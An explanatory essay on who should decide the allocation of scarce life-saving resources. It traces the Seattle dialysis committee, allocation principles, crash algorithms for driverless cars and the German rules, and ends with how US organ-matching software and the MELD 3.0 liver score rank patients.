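# Should machines decide who gets scarce life-saving resources?

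## What is being decided, and who decided it before?

An allocation decision is a choice of who receives a life-saving resource, such as an organ, a ventilator, a hospital bed or a rescuer's help, when there is not enough for everyone who needs it. Doctors, committees and bystanders used to make most of these decisions one case at a time. Many of them now follow rules that people write in advance and computers apply, and researchers have begun to test whether computers could make the choice themselves.

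The hard cases are a minority of shortages in health care. In these cases, the resource, such as a donor heart, cannot be divided, several people will probably die without it, and nobody can produce another in time. Persad, Wertheimer and Emanuel (2009), in *Principles for allocation of scarce medical interventions*, point out that treating people equally then has to mean giving them equal chances of getting the resource. They also distinguish such resources from money, because a government can spend money on something other than health, whereas a heart that one patient does not get goes to another patient.

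People made such decisions long before computers did. Persad and colleagues recount that in the 1940s an expert committee gave the new drug penicillin to American soldiers before civilians. The committee based its decisions on how well the drug was likely to work and how soon the patient could return to duty, and it did not consult the public. A case in Seattle some twenty years later did the most to start the modern debate.

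### The Seattle dialysis committee

Until 1960, permanent kidney failure was always fatal. Dialysis machines, which clean the blood outside the body, already existed. But connecting a patient destroyed an artery and a vein each time, so doctors could use dialysis only for people whose kidneys were likely to recover after a few sessions. Belding Scribner, a kidney specialist at the University of Washington, solved this problem with a U-shaped Teflon tube that stayed in the patient's arm. *What Scribner Wrought* (Sanford, 2009) reports that the first patient to receive one, a dying 39-year-old machinist, lived eleven more years. A treatment centre with three beds opened in a Seattle basement in January 1962. According to University of Washington Magazine's *A stroke of genius saved countless lives with dialysis*, 60 patients needed its 12 places.

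The doctors did not want to choose among their own patients. A board of physicians first removed candidates who were medically or psychiatrically unsuitable, and the county medical society appointed seven unpaid citizens to choose among the rest. The journalist Shana Alexander (1962) described their work in *Life* magazine. The seven were a lawyer, a minister, a banker, a housewife, a state official, a labour leader and a surgeon. They kept their names secret and preferred not to know the patients' names. Two kidney specialists briefed them at the start and told them there were no guidelines.

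The committee began with fixed rules. The doctors recommended rejecting everyone over 45, because older patients often develop other serious illnesses, and children, because the treatment might terrify them. The members added a rule that only residents of Washington State could apply, because state taxes had paid for the research. One member admitted that this was arbitrary. Alexander estimated that these rules improved a remaining candidate's odds from one in 50 to about one in four, which means they excluded most candidates before the committee discussed anyone individually.

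To choose among the remaining candidates, the members drew up a list of factors that included age, sex, marital status, number of dependants, income, net worth, emotional stability, education, occupation and future potential. Alexander reconstructed, from the members' memories, a meeting at which five candidates were considered for two places. The committee passed over a housewife from Walla Walla whose husband could not afford to move the family to Seattle. The housewife on the committee pointed to a chemist and an accountant as the best educated. The surgeon took a small businessman's church work as a sign of character, and the lawyer replied that it would also help the man face a slow death. The labour leader argued that a widow with three children would remarry more easily than a widow with six. After an hour and a half, they chose the businessman and an aircraft worker with six children.

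Alexander noticed how much depended on luck. A candidate's chances were affected by who else was on the list that month, and perhaps by how well their doctor wrote up the case. The state official conceded that the committee had been deciding on a "virtually intuitive basis". The banker wondered what would happen when two candidates had the same job, income and number of children. At their first meeting the members had seriously discussed drawing straws, and the surgeon had been almost ready to vote for it. According to the magazine Governing, the committee chose ten of the first 17 patients it saw, and the other seven died.

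Ross (2012) writes in *God Panels and the History of Hemodialysis in America* that the committee agreed on "social worth" as its main criterion. The account from 1962 shows less agreement. The lawyer believed that a person's contribution to society should decide the matter, but doubted whether a great symphony would outweigh the needs of a mother of six. The labour leader disregarded a man's job, education and wealth, and looked for willpower and religion. The members seem to have considered the same list of facts but disagreed about how to use them.

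*Life* had sent Alexander to report on the new tube, but she focused on the committee instead. Her 10,000-word article was the longest the magazine ever published, and it turned a little-known local committee into a national controversy. An NBC documentary in 1965 revealed that patients also had to guarantee $10,000 a year for three years. In 1967 David Sanders and Jesse Dukeminier attacked the committee in a law review article that Sanford calls influential. They argued that its members judged people by the values of middle-class suburbs, and that the Pacific Northwest was "no place for a Henry David Thoreau with bad kidneys". They accepted that wide discretion might be defensible while dialysis was experimental. But once it was an established treatment, they thought almost any other method, including an impersonal one, was better than comparing the worth of individuals case by case. Some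 scholars date the field of bioethics from this dispute.

Doctors share the blame with the laymen. London had no lay committee, but the kidney doctor Stanley Shaldon later described the patients best suited to dialysis there as people with a stable marriage, their own home, private transport and enough income, according to the medical lecture *Harveian Oration 2025*.

The Seattle committee stopped choosing patients in 1971, when state money, private insurance and donations could pay for every medically eligible patient referred to the centre. On 30 September 1972 the US Senate voted 52 to 3, after perhaps half an hour of debate, to extend Medicare, the federal insurance programme for people over 65, to people of any age with permanent kidney failure. The law took effect in July 1973 and covered more than 90 per cent of the population.

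Public outrage only partly explains why Congress extended Medicare to kidney patients. Rettig (1991), in *Origins of the Medicare Kidney Disease Entitlement*, lists publicity about lives lost among the causes, along with a growing number of patients and clinics, years of lobbying, and the decision to bring disabled people into Medicare in the same bill. Congress also expected national health insurance to follow within a few years. The expansion improved survival, though modestly at first. Andersen (2018), in *Effects of Medicare Coverage for the Chronically Ill on Health Insurance, Utilization*, estimates that it prevented between 174 and 325 deaths a year among white Americans aged 45 to 64, the group in the study's mortality analysis. The programme then grew far beyond forecasts, to 437,000 patients and $23.9 billion a year by 2007.

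Money could end the shortage of dialysis machines because manufacturers could build more, but the shortage continues where money is lacking. *Chronic Kidney Disease*, a history of long-term kidney care, cites an estimate that between 2.3 and 7.1 million people died in 2010 without access to dialysis. Money cannot produce a matching heart on the day a patient needs one, or a thousand ventilators in the first week of an epidemic. A committee like Seattle's is also hard to use in an epidemic. *What if some patients are more “important” than others?*, an article on emergency care during Covid-19, contrasts the slow course of kidney failure with ventilator decisions, which doctors must make within hours or occasionally minutes. Someone therefore has to set the criteria for choosing between patients beforehand.

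### Principles of allocation

Persad and colleagues argue that the choice of who gets a scarce resource can't be left to medicine by giving it to whoever has the greatest medical need. Medical facts can establish how long a patient is likely to live after a transplant, but not whether living longer should count for more than needing the transplant urgently. They set out eight principles in four groups: treating people equally, favouring the worst off, maximising total benefit, and promoting or rewarding usefulness to society.

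A hypothetical case with invented figures shows how much the principles differ. A hospital has one free ventilator and three patients who need it today. "Years left" means the years a patient can expect to live after recovering.

| Patient | Order of arrival | Chance of survival without ventilator | Chance with ventilator | Years left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alma, 70, retired | First | 20% | 90% | 10 |
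| Bruno, 45, intensive-care nurse | Second | 5% | 45% | 30 |
| Chloe, 20, student | Third | 10% | 60% | 50 |

Under "save the most lives", a single ventilator goes to the patient whose chance of survival it raises the most. That is Alma, whose chance rises by 70 percentage points, compared with 50 for Chloe and 40 for Bruno. Counting life-years means multiplying each rise by the years the patient would have left if they survived. Chloe then gains the most, with 0.5 × 50 = 25 expected years, compared with 0.4 × 30 = 12 for Bruno and 0.7 × 10 = 7 for Alma.

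| Principle | Who gets the ventilator | Verdict of Persad and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery | Any of them, with a one-in-three chance each | Include |
| Waiting time (first come, first served) | Alma | Exclude |
| Sickest first | Bruno | Exclude |
| Youngest first | Chloe | Include |
| Most lives | Alma | Include |
| Most life-years | Chloe | Include |
| Usefulness to others | Bruno | Include only in some public health emergencies |

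The eighth principle, reciprocity, rewards past service or sacrifice. It too might favour Bruno, if he fell ill while caring for infectious patients.

People who share a broad value can still disagree about who should get the resource. Of those who want to help the worst off, some may choose Bruno, who is worst off today, and others Chloe, who has lived the fewest years. Of those who want to do the most good, people who count lives will choose Alma, and people who count years will choose Chloe.

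Persad and colleagues distinguish principles that are merely insufficient, which leave out something relevant, from principles that are flawed, which include something irrelevant. A lottery is quick and hard to corrupt, but it is insufficient because it gives the same chance to someone who would gain 40 years as to someone who would gain four months. Waiting time is worse in practice than a lottery, though it looks like a natural one, because people with money, information and a fast way to the hospital tend to arrive first.

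Their case against the rule of treating the sickest first is more contentious, because many doctors and much of the public feel a strong duty to rescue whoever is closest to death. The case is that the rule makes sense only if the shortage is about to end. If a second ventilator arrives tomorrow, giving Bruno the first may allow both him and another patient to survive. If none is coming, the rule favours Bruno simply because his illness has progressed faster, regardless of how much the ventilator will help him.

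The principles they keep also have problems. If the choice is between saving one 20-year-old with 60 years ahead and three 70-year-olds with ten years each, counting lives favours the three, while counting years favours the one. Strict priority to the youngest would put a two-month-old baby ahead of Chloe, which most people find wrong. Critics also call any use of age discriminatory. The authors answer that age differs from race or sex because every person lives through different stages of life. Even under a rule that favours 25-year-olds over 65-year-olds, everyone who is 65 now was once 25. This argument applies less well to a 65-year-old who lived under a different rule when young.

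No single principle is enough, so they recommend a mixture called the complete lives system. It gives the highest priority to people between about 15 and 40, and also considers prognosis, the number of lives saved and, between roughly equal candidates, a lottery. Cookson and Dolan report in *Principles of justice in health care rationing* that ordinary people who discussed a choice among four patients also seemed to favour a mixture. Chloe would probably get the ventilator under the complete lives system. But its proposers call it a framework, not an algorithm, and give no weights for balancing Chloe's age against Alma's better odds. Anyone who wants a computer to apply the system has to choose those weights, and that choice decides a good part of the moral question.

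### What it can mean for a machine to decide

When people say that a machine decides who lives, they may have any of three quite different arrangements in mind.

A machine can execute a written rule. Suppose the hospital adopts the rule "most expected life-years gained, ties broken by lot", and doctors enter the figures for Alma, Bruno and Chloe. The computer calculates each patient's expected gain, ranks the three and prints Chloe's name. A clerk could get the same result by hand. The people who wrote the rule made every judgement about whose claim is stronger, and anyone who objects can argue with them.

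A machine can also predict an outcome that a rule uses. A statistical model fitted to the records of past patients, instead of a doctor, may estimate that Chloe has a 60 per cent chance of surviving with the ventilator. People still choose the rule, but the estimate can change who gets the ventilator. If the model put Chloe's chance at 30 per cent, her expected gain would fall from 25 years to 10, and the ventilator would go to Bruno. People also have to choose the target variable, which is the outcome the model is built to predict. A rule that ranks patients by predicted survival to the end of the hospital stay favours Alma, while one that ranks them by predicted years of life favours Chloe. Several organ scores now in use combine a prediction with a written rule in this way.

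The third possibility is a machine that chooses without a written rule for weighing age against urgency. A language model, an AI system that is trained on large amounts of text and can answer questions, might read descriptions of the three patients and pick one. Its answer would reflect patterns from its training rather than a ranking that a hospital or legislature had approved. In one respect this resembles Seattle, where seven people received a file of facts but no instructions on how to weigh them.

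An argument for one of these arrangements need not support the others. In *Can algorithms make the rationing of care more equitable and just?*, Segal imagines two emergency patients, one with a suspected stroke and one with suspected bleeding in the skull, who both urgently need a brain scan. Everybody accepts that the most urgent case goes first, but doctors may disagree about which case that is, and each has a reason to exaggerate on behalf of their own patient. Segal argues that an algorithm would treat similar cases the same way whoever the doctor was, though only once the technology has matured. This argument supports using machines to apply rules and predict outcomes, but not to choose which principle of justice they should serve, a question Segal deliberately leaves open.

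People can also choose how much of the decision to hand over. A system may give advice, which a doctor considers before making the choice. It may set a default, which takes effect unless somebody overrides it. Or it may be automatic, with nobody reviewing its output before it takes effect. Only the default and automatic systems involve delegation, in the sense of letting the output settle the decision.

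Any of these degrees of delegation is possible with any kind of machine. A hospital could let a lottery program assign the ventilator automatically, which would be complete delegation even though the program makes no judgment about the patients. A doctor could also ask a language model to assess Alma, Bruno and Chloe and then ignore its answer, in which case the model has made a judgment but decided nothing. In practice, advice can act as a default, because a doctor with ten minutes, three failing patients and a name already on the screen may have the full right to override the machine but little chance to do so.

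## What changes when the choice is fixed in advance?

People usually write an allocation rule before anyone knows which patients will need a ventilator. The Seattle committee instead compared particular candidates without a written ranking. In *Tragic Choices* (1978), the legal scholars Guido Calabresi and Philip Bobbitt tried to explain why a society might prefer the committee.

Calabresi and Bobbitt's book separates first-order decisions, about how much of a scarce good to provide, from second-order decisions, about who gets it. When Congress agreed in 1972 to pay for dialysis, it made a first-order decision that spared American hospitals most of the second-order ones. They argued that natural limits seldom determine the first-order decision. A country can usually provide more of a treatment by giving up something else, so each patient who goes without is a reminder that it chose not to.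 The same country probably also says that life has no price. It is hard to defend both the choice and the claim in public, and this conflict makes the choice tragic in their sense.

Calabresi and Bobbitt considered several ways of making second-order decisions, and each conflicts with something people care about. A market lets the rich buy survival. Officials who publish criteria have to state whose life comes first. A lottery ignores differences that most people think matter, and custom works only while nobody examines it closely. They thought that societies therefore mix these methods and move from one to another as the faults of the current one become obvious.

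Jury-like bodies are attractive here because they can choose between candidates without declaring, as a general rule, that a father of six counts for more than a widow with three children. A jury is drawn from the community, decides one case, announces a result without reasons and disbands. Calabresi and Bobbitt called such bodies "aresponsible", because they answer to no one. The Seattle committee had most of these features, but the same people sat at meeting after meeting, and their reasoning became public when Shana Alexander published their discussions. Withholding reasons also hides prejudice as well as painful trade-offs, and it leaves a losing candidate with nothing to argue against.

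A jury can decide without explaining why, but a written rule makes the criteria visible. If a program deducts points for age, anyone who can read the rule knows how many. With a language model, some of the reasons would again be hidden, but the decision would lack a jury's claim to come from the community.

### Better odds for everyone

The case for fixing a rule early depends on people not yet knowing how it will affect them. Suppose a region expects 100 patients who will survive with a ventilator and die without one. Its ventilators can provide 60 weeks of treatment in total. Eighty patients need one week each. The other 20 need two weeks each because their lungs heal slowly.

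A lottery that gives everyone the same chance saves about half of each group, or 40 short-stay patients, who use 40 weeks, and ten long-stay patients, who use the other 20. A rule that prioritizes the shortest stays uses all 60 weeks for short-stay patients and saves 60 of them.

| Rule | Short-stay patients saved (of 80) | Long-stay patients saved (of 20) | Total saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery | 40 (50%) | 10 (50%) | 50 |
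| Shortest stay first | 60 (75%) | 0 (0%) | 60 |
| Shortest stay first, with 8 weeks reserved for long-stay patients | 52 (65%) | 4 (20%) | 56 |

Someone who doesn't know which group they will be in has a 60 per cent chance of surviving under the shortest-stay rule and a 50 per cent chance under the lottery. The rule is therefore in the interest of each of the 100 people, so all of them could agree to it. Some are later turned away, but they accepted the rule when it improved their odds.

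But some of the 20 already know who they are. A person with a lifelong lung disease does not have an 80 per cent chance of belonging to the luckier group. Moving from the lottery to the shortest-stay rule takes this person from an even chance to none, and the rule was never a good bet for them. A defender of the rule can answer that people should not choose rules by what suits them, so they ought to reason as if they did not know which group they were in. But that is a moral demand that needs its own defence, and it no longer rests on what each person would gain.

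Even people who accept the demand may not choose the rule that saves the most. John Rawls, who made the "veil of ignorance" famous in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), thought that people choosing behind it would protect the worst off rather than gamble on a high average. If the worst off are the group with the lowest chance of survival, this reasoning favours the lottery, under which nobody's chance falls below 50 per cent. The last row of the table shows a compromise in which reserving eight weeks gives the long-stay patients a one-in-five chance. It saves four fewer lives than the strictest rule and six more than the lottery.

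The strength of the objection depends on what the rule uses to rank people. Because everyone ages, a newborn cannot know whether a preference for the young will help or harm them in the end. A rule that ranks people by a condition present from birth puts the same people last every time, and they often fare badly under other rules too. Timing matters for the same reason. If a hospital adopts the shortest-stay rule years before an epidemic, more people are uncertain how it will affect them than if the hospital adopts it when the wards are already full.

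Fixing the rule early also changes how decision-makers see the people affected. In *The Life You Save May Be Your Own*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1968) contrasted identified lives with statistical ones. Many strangers will send small donations when a six-year-old girl needs thousands of dollars for an operation that will keep her alive until Christmas, but hardly anyone will give money when a hospital system will decay without a new sales tax and cause a few more deaths that nobody can trace.

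People who write an allocation rule are deciding about statistical lives, because they don't yet know who the patients will be. Compared with the lottery, the shortest-stay rule saves 20 short-stay patients who would have died and loses ten long-stay patients who would have lived. The doctor who applies the rule sees one of those ten in a bed, while the two people who will need that patient's two ventilator-weeks may not be ill yet. The doctor may have a real reason to make an exception, but it would harm people the doctor can't see. This is a reason to settle the rule away from the bedside, and it is also why the result can seem heartless to the patient's family.

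### Crash algorithms

Driverless cars are a different test of the argument because their makers must decide in advance how a car should behave when it cannot avoid a collision. Philosophers call the part of the software that controls this behavior a crash algorithm. Handing control back to the people inside would rarely work because they take too long to turn their attention to the road.

In *The Ethics of Accident-Algorithms for Self-Driving Cars*, Nyholm and Smids (2016) describe a heavy truck that suddenly leaves its lane and comes straight at a car with five passengers. All five will probably die unless the car swerves onto the pavement, where it will probably kill an elderly pedestrian. Many writers have compared such cases to the trolley problem, a set of thought experiments in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone sacrifices one. The puzzle is to explain the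 difference between two of these experiments. Most people think a bystander may pull a switch that sends the trolley towards one person on a side track, but most also think it wrong to push a heavy man off a footbridge to stop it.

Nyholm and Smids think it is misleading to compare programming a self-driving car for crashes with the trolley problem. The person at the switch is alone, has seconds to act and knows only how many people are on each track. Manufacturers, engineers, lawyers and citizens have months to agree on a crash algorithm, and they can consider anything that seems relevant. Philosophers also usually tell students to ignore whether the person would go to prison for pulling the switch, but a carmaker and the state that licenses its cars must know who will be held responsible for a death.

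Uncertainty also matters, because the car can only estimate the truck's weight and speed, how slippery the road is, whether the passengers are wearing seat belts, and whether the pedestrian will jump aside. In an invented example, each of the five passengers has a 30 per cent chance of dying if the car stays in its lane and risks a head-on collision, and the pedestrian has a 60 per cent chance of dying if it swerves. Staying means 1.5 expected deaths and swerving means 0.6, so a rule that minimises expected deaths makes the car swerve. But if the truck driver will probably steer back, so that each passenger's risk is only 10 per cent, staying means 0.5 expected deaths and the same rule keeps the car in its lane. Nyholm and Smids add that many people who would refuse to kill the pedestrian for certain might accept a 1 per cent risk to him for the sake of five others.

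They also note that different moral principles may suit planning and emergencies. Minimising expected deaths can seem a reasonable aim for people who write software for a whole fleet, but a strange standard for judging one frightened driver afterwards. This is close to the argument from better odds. *Crash Algorithms for Autonomous Cars* (Hübner and White, 2018) examines an attempt to derive a rule of minimising harm from the same premises, that each road user is self-interested and does not know what position they will occupy in a future accident.

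Road users can often claim more plausibly than patients that they don't know whom a rule will favour, because most people are drivers, passengers and pedestrians at different times. But they do know when they buy a car. *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem* (Nyholm, 2023) describes surveys by the psychologist Jean-François Bonnefon and colleagues, which found that people want other people's cars to minimise overall harm but their own car to protect its occupants. A Mercedes representative offered buyers that protection at the Paris motor show in 2016, saying that the company's cars would always put their occupants first. If every buyer gets such a car, pedestrians bear more of the risk. The philosopher Jason Millar has proposed letting owners choose the setting, but Nyholm and Smids reply that society would still have to agree to give owners that right,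 and that cars with different settings would be harder to coordinate.

Hübner and White reject the derivation for another reason. It treats everyone near a crash as interchangeable, but they think a person already in danger differs morally from a bystander whom the car would have to endanger. In their view, the pedestrian on the pavement has a claim that saving the five passengers does not override.

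### Are such crashes too rare to matter?

Engineers tend to find this remote from their work. Davnall (2019), in *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem*, argues from vehicle dynamics that a car in working order does best by braking as hard as it can, so it never faces the imagined choice. The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich adds that a car moving too fast to avoid a crash is also moving too fast to choose meaningfully between victims. Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, likewise recommends braking rather than swerving as the default, and points out that current systems cannot reliably detect a person's age, gender or social status. They sometimes cannot count the people in front of them.

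These points are strong objections to elaborate crash rules that compare one victim with another, but weaker evidence that the moral question disappears. Even "always brake in your lane" is a rule somebody chose in advance, and it favours people beside the road over people on it. Geoff Keeling, another philosopher, compares the imagined crashes to the ideal gas law, which describes no actual gas exactly but still helps physicists think. *Why Everyone Has It Wrong About the Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles* also holds that a lack of realism alone does not make the cases useless. A critic has to identify a difference that stops a judgement about the imagined case from applying to real roads.

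The choice also arises, much less dramatically, in ordinary driving. Suppose a car passes a cyclist while a lorry comes the other way, and keeping 20 centimetres closer to the lorry raises the car passenger's risk of death by one in ten million and lowers the cyclist's by three in ten million. No single journey contains a dilemma, but over 100 million such passes, the setting would lead to ten more passenger deaths and 30 fewer cyclist deaths. Engineers who choose the distance are allocating risk between two groups, whether or not they think of it that way, and they cannot know in advance who will die or be saved.

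A system that reduces total deaths can also increase deaths among some people. Hölzer warns that a system built to reduce the total number of crashes might shift danger from people in cars to people outside them. The physical limits of sensors also put children at greater risk, without anyone intending it, because smaller objects are harder to detect.

### What the public said

One way to choose a rule in advance is to ask the public. Awad and colleagues (2018) did this in *The Moral Machine Experiment*. Their website showed visitors cartoons of a driverless car with two possible paths, each of which would kill somebody, and asked which the car should take. It collected about 40 million answers in ten languages from people in 233 countries and territories. Visitors tended to spare the larger group, the young and people of high status. The preference for the young was strong across the world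 but, as the Montreal AI Ethics Institute notes, much weaker in a cluster of mostly East Asian countries. Countries also differed over whether people who break traffic rules deserve less protection.

Some of these preferences seem to have arisen because the format forced a choice. In *Life and Death Decisions of Autonomous Vehicles*, Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray (2020) ran a much smaller study that added the option of treating both sides equally. Hölzer reports that support for saving people of high status fell from 79.7 per cent to 12.7 per cent. The effect on the preference for saving more lives is less clear. A book by Norbert Paulo and Lando Kirchmair cites the study as evidence that 81.6 per cent still wanted to save the larger number and only 17.9 per cent chose equality, but Hölzer went back to the supplementary data and reads the two figures the other way round. If Hölzer is right,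 the survey evidence for even the least controversial preference is weaker than many writers assume.

The philosopher John Harris objects to the whole survey, arguing that a society should settle matters of life and death through slow legal and moral deliberation rather than quick reactions to cartoons. The researchers answer that even a perfect rule would be useless if the public refused to ride in cars that followed it. Both can be right, since a government can learn what people would tolerate without basing the law on a survey. Bonnefon has said that the team included social status partly to show the limits of such surveys as a guide to policy.

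### Germany's rules

In 2016 Germany's transport ministry set up an Ethics Commission on automated driving. Its members were philosophers, lawyers, engineers and industry representatives, led by Udo Di Fabio, a former judge of the Federal Constitutional Court. It published 20 rules in June 2017. According to the Science Media Center's *Ethik-Kommission zum automatisierten Fahren legt Richtlinien vor*, the commission held that automated cars should be licensed only if they were expected to cause less harm than human drivers, and that nobody can program a clear solution to a true dilemma, such as a choice between killing an old person and a young one.

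The commission still limited what a programmer may do. A car must put human life before property. According to a summary by iMOVE Australia, when an accident is unavoidable, the car may not distinguish between people by age, gender, or physical or mental constitution. The same rule forbids offsetting victims against one another, though under it general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. People who create the risks of traffic must not sacrifice those who have no part in them, which seems to protect pedestrians from a swerving car.

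These statements are consistent because they concern different points in time. The commission accepted that software which lowers the risk equally for every road user is in everyone's interest, including those it later fails to save, as long as nobody can yet identify them. It refused to infer from this that a car in an emergency may kill one identified person to save several others.

A shorter version became law four years later. The government's bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (Deutscher Bundestag, 2021), added section 1e to the Road Traffic Act. It requires self-driving cars to have an accident-avoidance system designed to prevent and reduce damage. If the system cannot avoid damaging one protected interest or another, it must consider their importance and give human life the highest priority. If it cannot avoid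 endangering one human life or another, it may not weight those lives by personal characteristics.

The government based this on the constitutional guarantees of human dignity and the right to life. It said a general rule setting limits for programmers was more suitable than a list of particular dilemmas, which would always have gaps. Under the bill, a person called the technical supervisor must be able to switch the car off from outside, but need not watch it continuously and so could hardly intervene in a crash. If the supervisor orders a manoeuvre that would endanger people, the car must not carry it out and must put itself into a safe state.

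Section 1e settles the easier half of the problem by forbidding a car to use wealth or age in its choice. Almost everyone who has time to reflect agrees that a car should not prefer the rich, and the ban changes little for a car that cannot recognise either trait. The section does not mention the number of people at risk. The duty to reduce damage might favour five passengers over one pedestrian, while the commission's protection for uninvolved people favours the pedestrian, and the section does not establish which takes priority. Practice has not required an answer either. *Autonomes Fahren* (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, 2026), a paper by the German parliament's research service, reports that driverless cars may operate only in approved areas and that manufacturers had not introduced them in significant numbers by May 2026.

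### Reflex and intention

A driver who swerves into a pedestrian to avoid a truck has perhaps half a second to react. Most people would excuse the driver, withholding blame without deciding whether the swerve was right. An engineer who writes that swerve into a self-driving car's software months earlier cannot use that excuse and has to justify the rule. Nyholm and Smids similarly describe the car as carrying out a decision that people made earlier. Leaving the rule unwritten would not help the engineer because, as Hübner and White observe, the car will react somehow in an unavoidable accident, if only through the general design of its controls.

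A person can plan an outcome in advance without intending it. The doctrine of double effect, a principle in moral philosophy, distinguishes harm that someone aims at from harm they only foresee. Hölzer cites two examples from the philosopher Philippa Foot: a judge who has an innocent man executed to prevent a riot, and the driver of a runaway trolley who steers towards one person instead of five. The judge needs the man to die, but the driver would be glad if the person on the track jumped clear.

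By this test, a rule that minimises expected deaths does not aim at anyone's death, even if the people who wrote it deliberated for a long time. They know that a large enough fleet will eventually kill somebody, but a government that sets a speed limit also knows that some people will die. Paulo and Kirchmair describe a case that fails the test. A car with failed brakes is heading for five pedestrians, and the only way to stop it is to send a small car with one passenger into its path. A program that did this would use the passenger's car as a barrier, which they compare to pushing the man off the footbridge. If a rule that prefers young victims to old ones, or the reverse, is wrong, it is wrong because it ranks people by what they are, not because it requires anyone's death. The ban on using personal characteristics therefore does not depend on showing that a programmed swerve is intentional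 killing.

The distinction also exposes a limit of the argument from better odds. In 1975 John Harris, who later criticised the Moral Machine, described a "survival lottery" in which a computer picks healthy people at random and doctors kill them for their organs. Each death would save two or more patients, so everyone's chance of a long life would rise, and a person who did not know their future health would have a selfish reason to agree. Harris defended the idea in earnest, but most people find it monstrous. In 1996 Frances Kamm raised a milder version of the problem. She imagined an ambulance whose makers must program it either always to rush patients to hospital, even if it hits pedestrians on the way, or never to do so. If rushing saves more people than it kills, the argument from better odds favours it, but many people will still hesitate.

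A rule that improves everyone's odds seems easier to justify when it decides whom to rescue than when it decides whom to harm. A hospital that gives its only free ventilator to Chloe fails to save Alma and Bruno, but it does not use them or put them in new danger. A swerving car does put the pedestrian in new danger. Taking a ventilator from a patient already using it falls somewhere between these two cases, and German triage law had to address it separately.

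## How do computers already rank patients for organs?

In the United States, a computer ranks patients whenever an organ from a deceased donor becomes available. It follows rules set by the Board of Directors of the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), a national body that Congress provided for in a 1984 law. The federal health department oversees the OPTN, largely through the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA). A non-profit contractor, the United Network for Organ Sharing (UNOS), built the software that applies the rules.

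### From donor to recipient

UNOS's *Is it really a list* compares the transplant waiting list to a pool of patients. When doctors at a transplant hospital decide that a patient should have a transplant, they add the patient to the pool and enter the medical facts. Patients have no place in line until there is an organ to offer, although many people picture a single list on which each patient slowly moves up.

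When someone who can donate organs dies, staff at an organ procurement organisation, which arranges donations in its area, enter the donor's blood and tissue type, body size and hospital, and the condition of each organ, into matching software. The software first removes every patient whose blood type, height, weight or other medical facts rule out a match, as UNOS's *How we match organs* explains. It then ranks the remaining patients by the rules for that type of organ. The resulting list, called a match run, applies only to that one organ, so the same patient might rank third for a liver in Ohio and fortieth for one in Texas the next day.

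The procurement organisation sends out electronic offers in the order of the match run. Each offer goes to the patient's transplant team, which considers the organ's condition, the patient's health that day and whether the journey is practical. The team has an hour to answer. If it declines, the offer passes to the next patient, who may be in another state. A surgeon who turns down a liver for one patient cannot redirect it to another of their own patients further down the match run.

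This can be slow. One member of OPTN's lung committee calculated that working through 20 patients could take at least 11 hours, because each patient's team gets 30 minutes after the first hour (OPTN, 2025, meeting minutes). Procurement staff sometimes offer organs out of order to save time, and the network has since changed the lung rules because of this practice.

### The liver urgency score

Livers go mainly to the patients most likely to die soon. Two groups of exceptionally urgent patients, Status 1A and Status 1B, come first (Wildhaber and Maurer, 2026, *International Perspectives on Pediatric Split-Liver Allocation*). Adults with sudden liver failure can qualify for Status 1A, but only children can qualify for 1B. A score called MELD (model for end-stage liver disease) ranks most of the other patients. Distance from the donor also counts, and children have some priority for livers from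 child donors.

MELD's target variable is death within 90 days on the waiting list. It leaves out how long the patient would live with a new liver, which the British liver score tries to predict. The network began using MELD in 2002 and added blood sodium to it in 2016. The current version, MELD 3.0, took effect on 13 July 2023, according to OPTN's *Notices of Implemented Actions*. It uses the patient's sex and five blood tests:

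- bilirubin, a pigment that builds up when the liver fails to clear it;
- INR, a measure of how slowly the blood clots;
- creatinine, a waste product that builds up when the kidneys fail;
- sodium, which tends to fall in advanced liver disease;
- albumin, a protein that the liver makes.

OPTN's *Improving Liver Allocation* (2022) gives the formula for adults, in which "ln" is the natural logarithm:

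MELD 3.0 = 6 + 1.33 (if female) + 4.56 × ln(bilirubin) + 9.09 × ln(INR) + 11.14 × ln(creatinine) + 0.82 × (137 − sodium) − 0.24 × (137 − sodium) × ln(bilirubin) + 1.85 × (3.5 − albumin) − 1.83 × (3.5 − albumin) × ln(creatinine)

Because of the logarithms, the score depends on how many times higher a value is. With normal sodium, doubling bilirubin adds about 3.2 points, whether it rises from 2 to 4 or from 10 to 20. The two subtracted products reduce the total when both tests in a pair are abnormal. Bilirubin, INR and creatinine values below 1.0 count as 1.0, and creatinine above 3.0 counts as 3.0. The formula also limits sodium to between 125 and 137, and albumin to between 1.5 and 3.5. The computer rounds the result to a whole number from 6 to 40.

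Take two invented patients. Dora's liver is failing badly, but her kidneys still work. Emil's liver tests are better, but his kidneys are failing.

| | Dora's result | Dora's points | Emil's result | Emil's points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | Female | 1.33 | Male | 0 |
| Bilirubin (mg/dL) | 3.0 | 5.01 | 1.4 | 1.53 |
| INR | 1.6 | 4.27 | 1.1 | 0.87 |
| Creatinine (mg/dL) | 1.1 | 1.06 | 3.6, counted as 3.0 | 12.24 |
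| Sodium (mmol/L) | 133 | 3.28 | 137 | 0 |
| Sodium and bilirubin together | | −1.05 | | 0 |
| Albumin (g/dL) | 2.2 | 2.41 | 3.3 | 0.37 |
| Albumin and creatinine together | | −0.23 | | −0.40 |
| Constant | | 6 | | 6 |
| Total | | 22.08 | | 20.61 |
| MELD 3.0 | | **22** | | **21** |

Dora scores one point higher than Emil. Under the formula used until July 2023, Emil would have had 21 points and Dora 20. Small choices in the new version determine who ranks first. Without the 1.33 points for women, the two would tie at 21. If the creatinine limit had stayed at 4.0, Emil would have 23 points and rank first.

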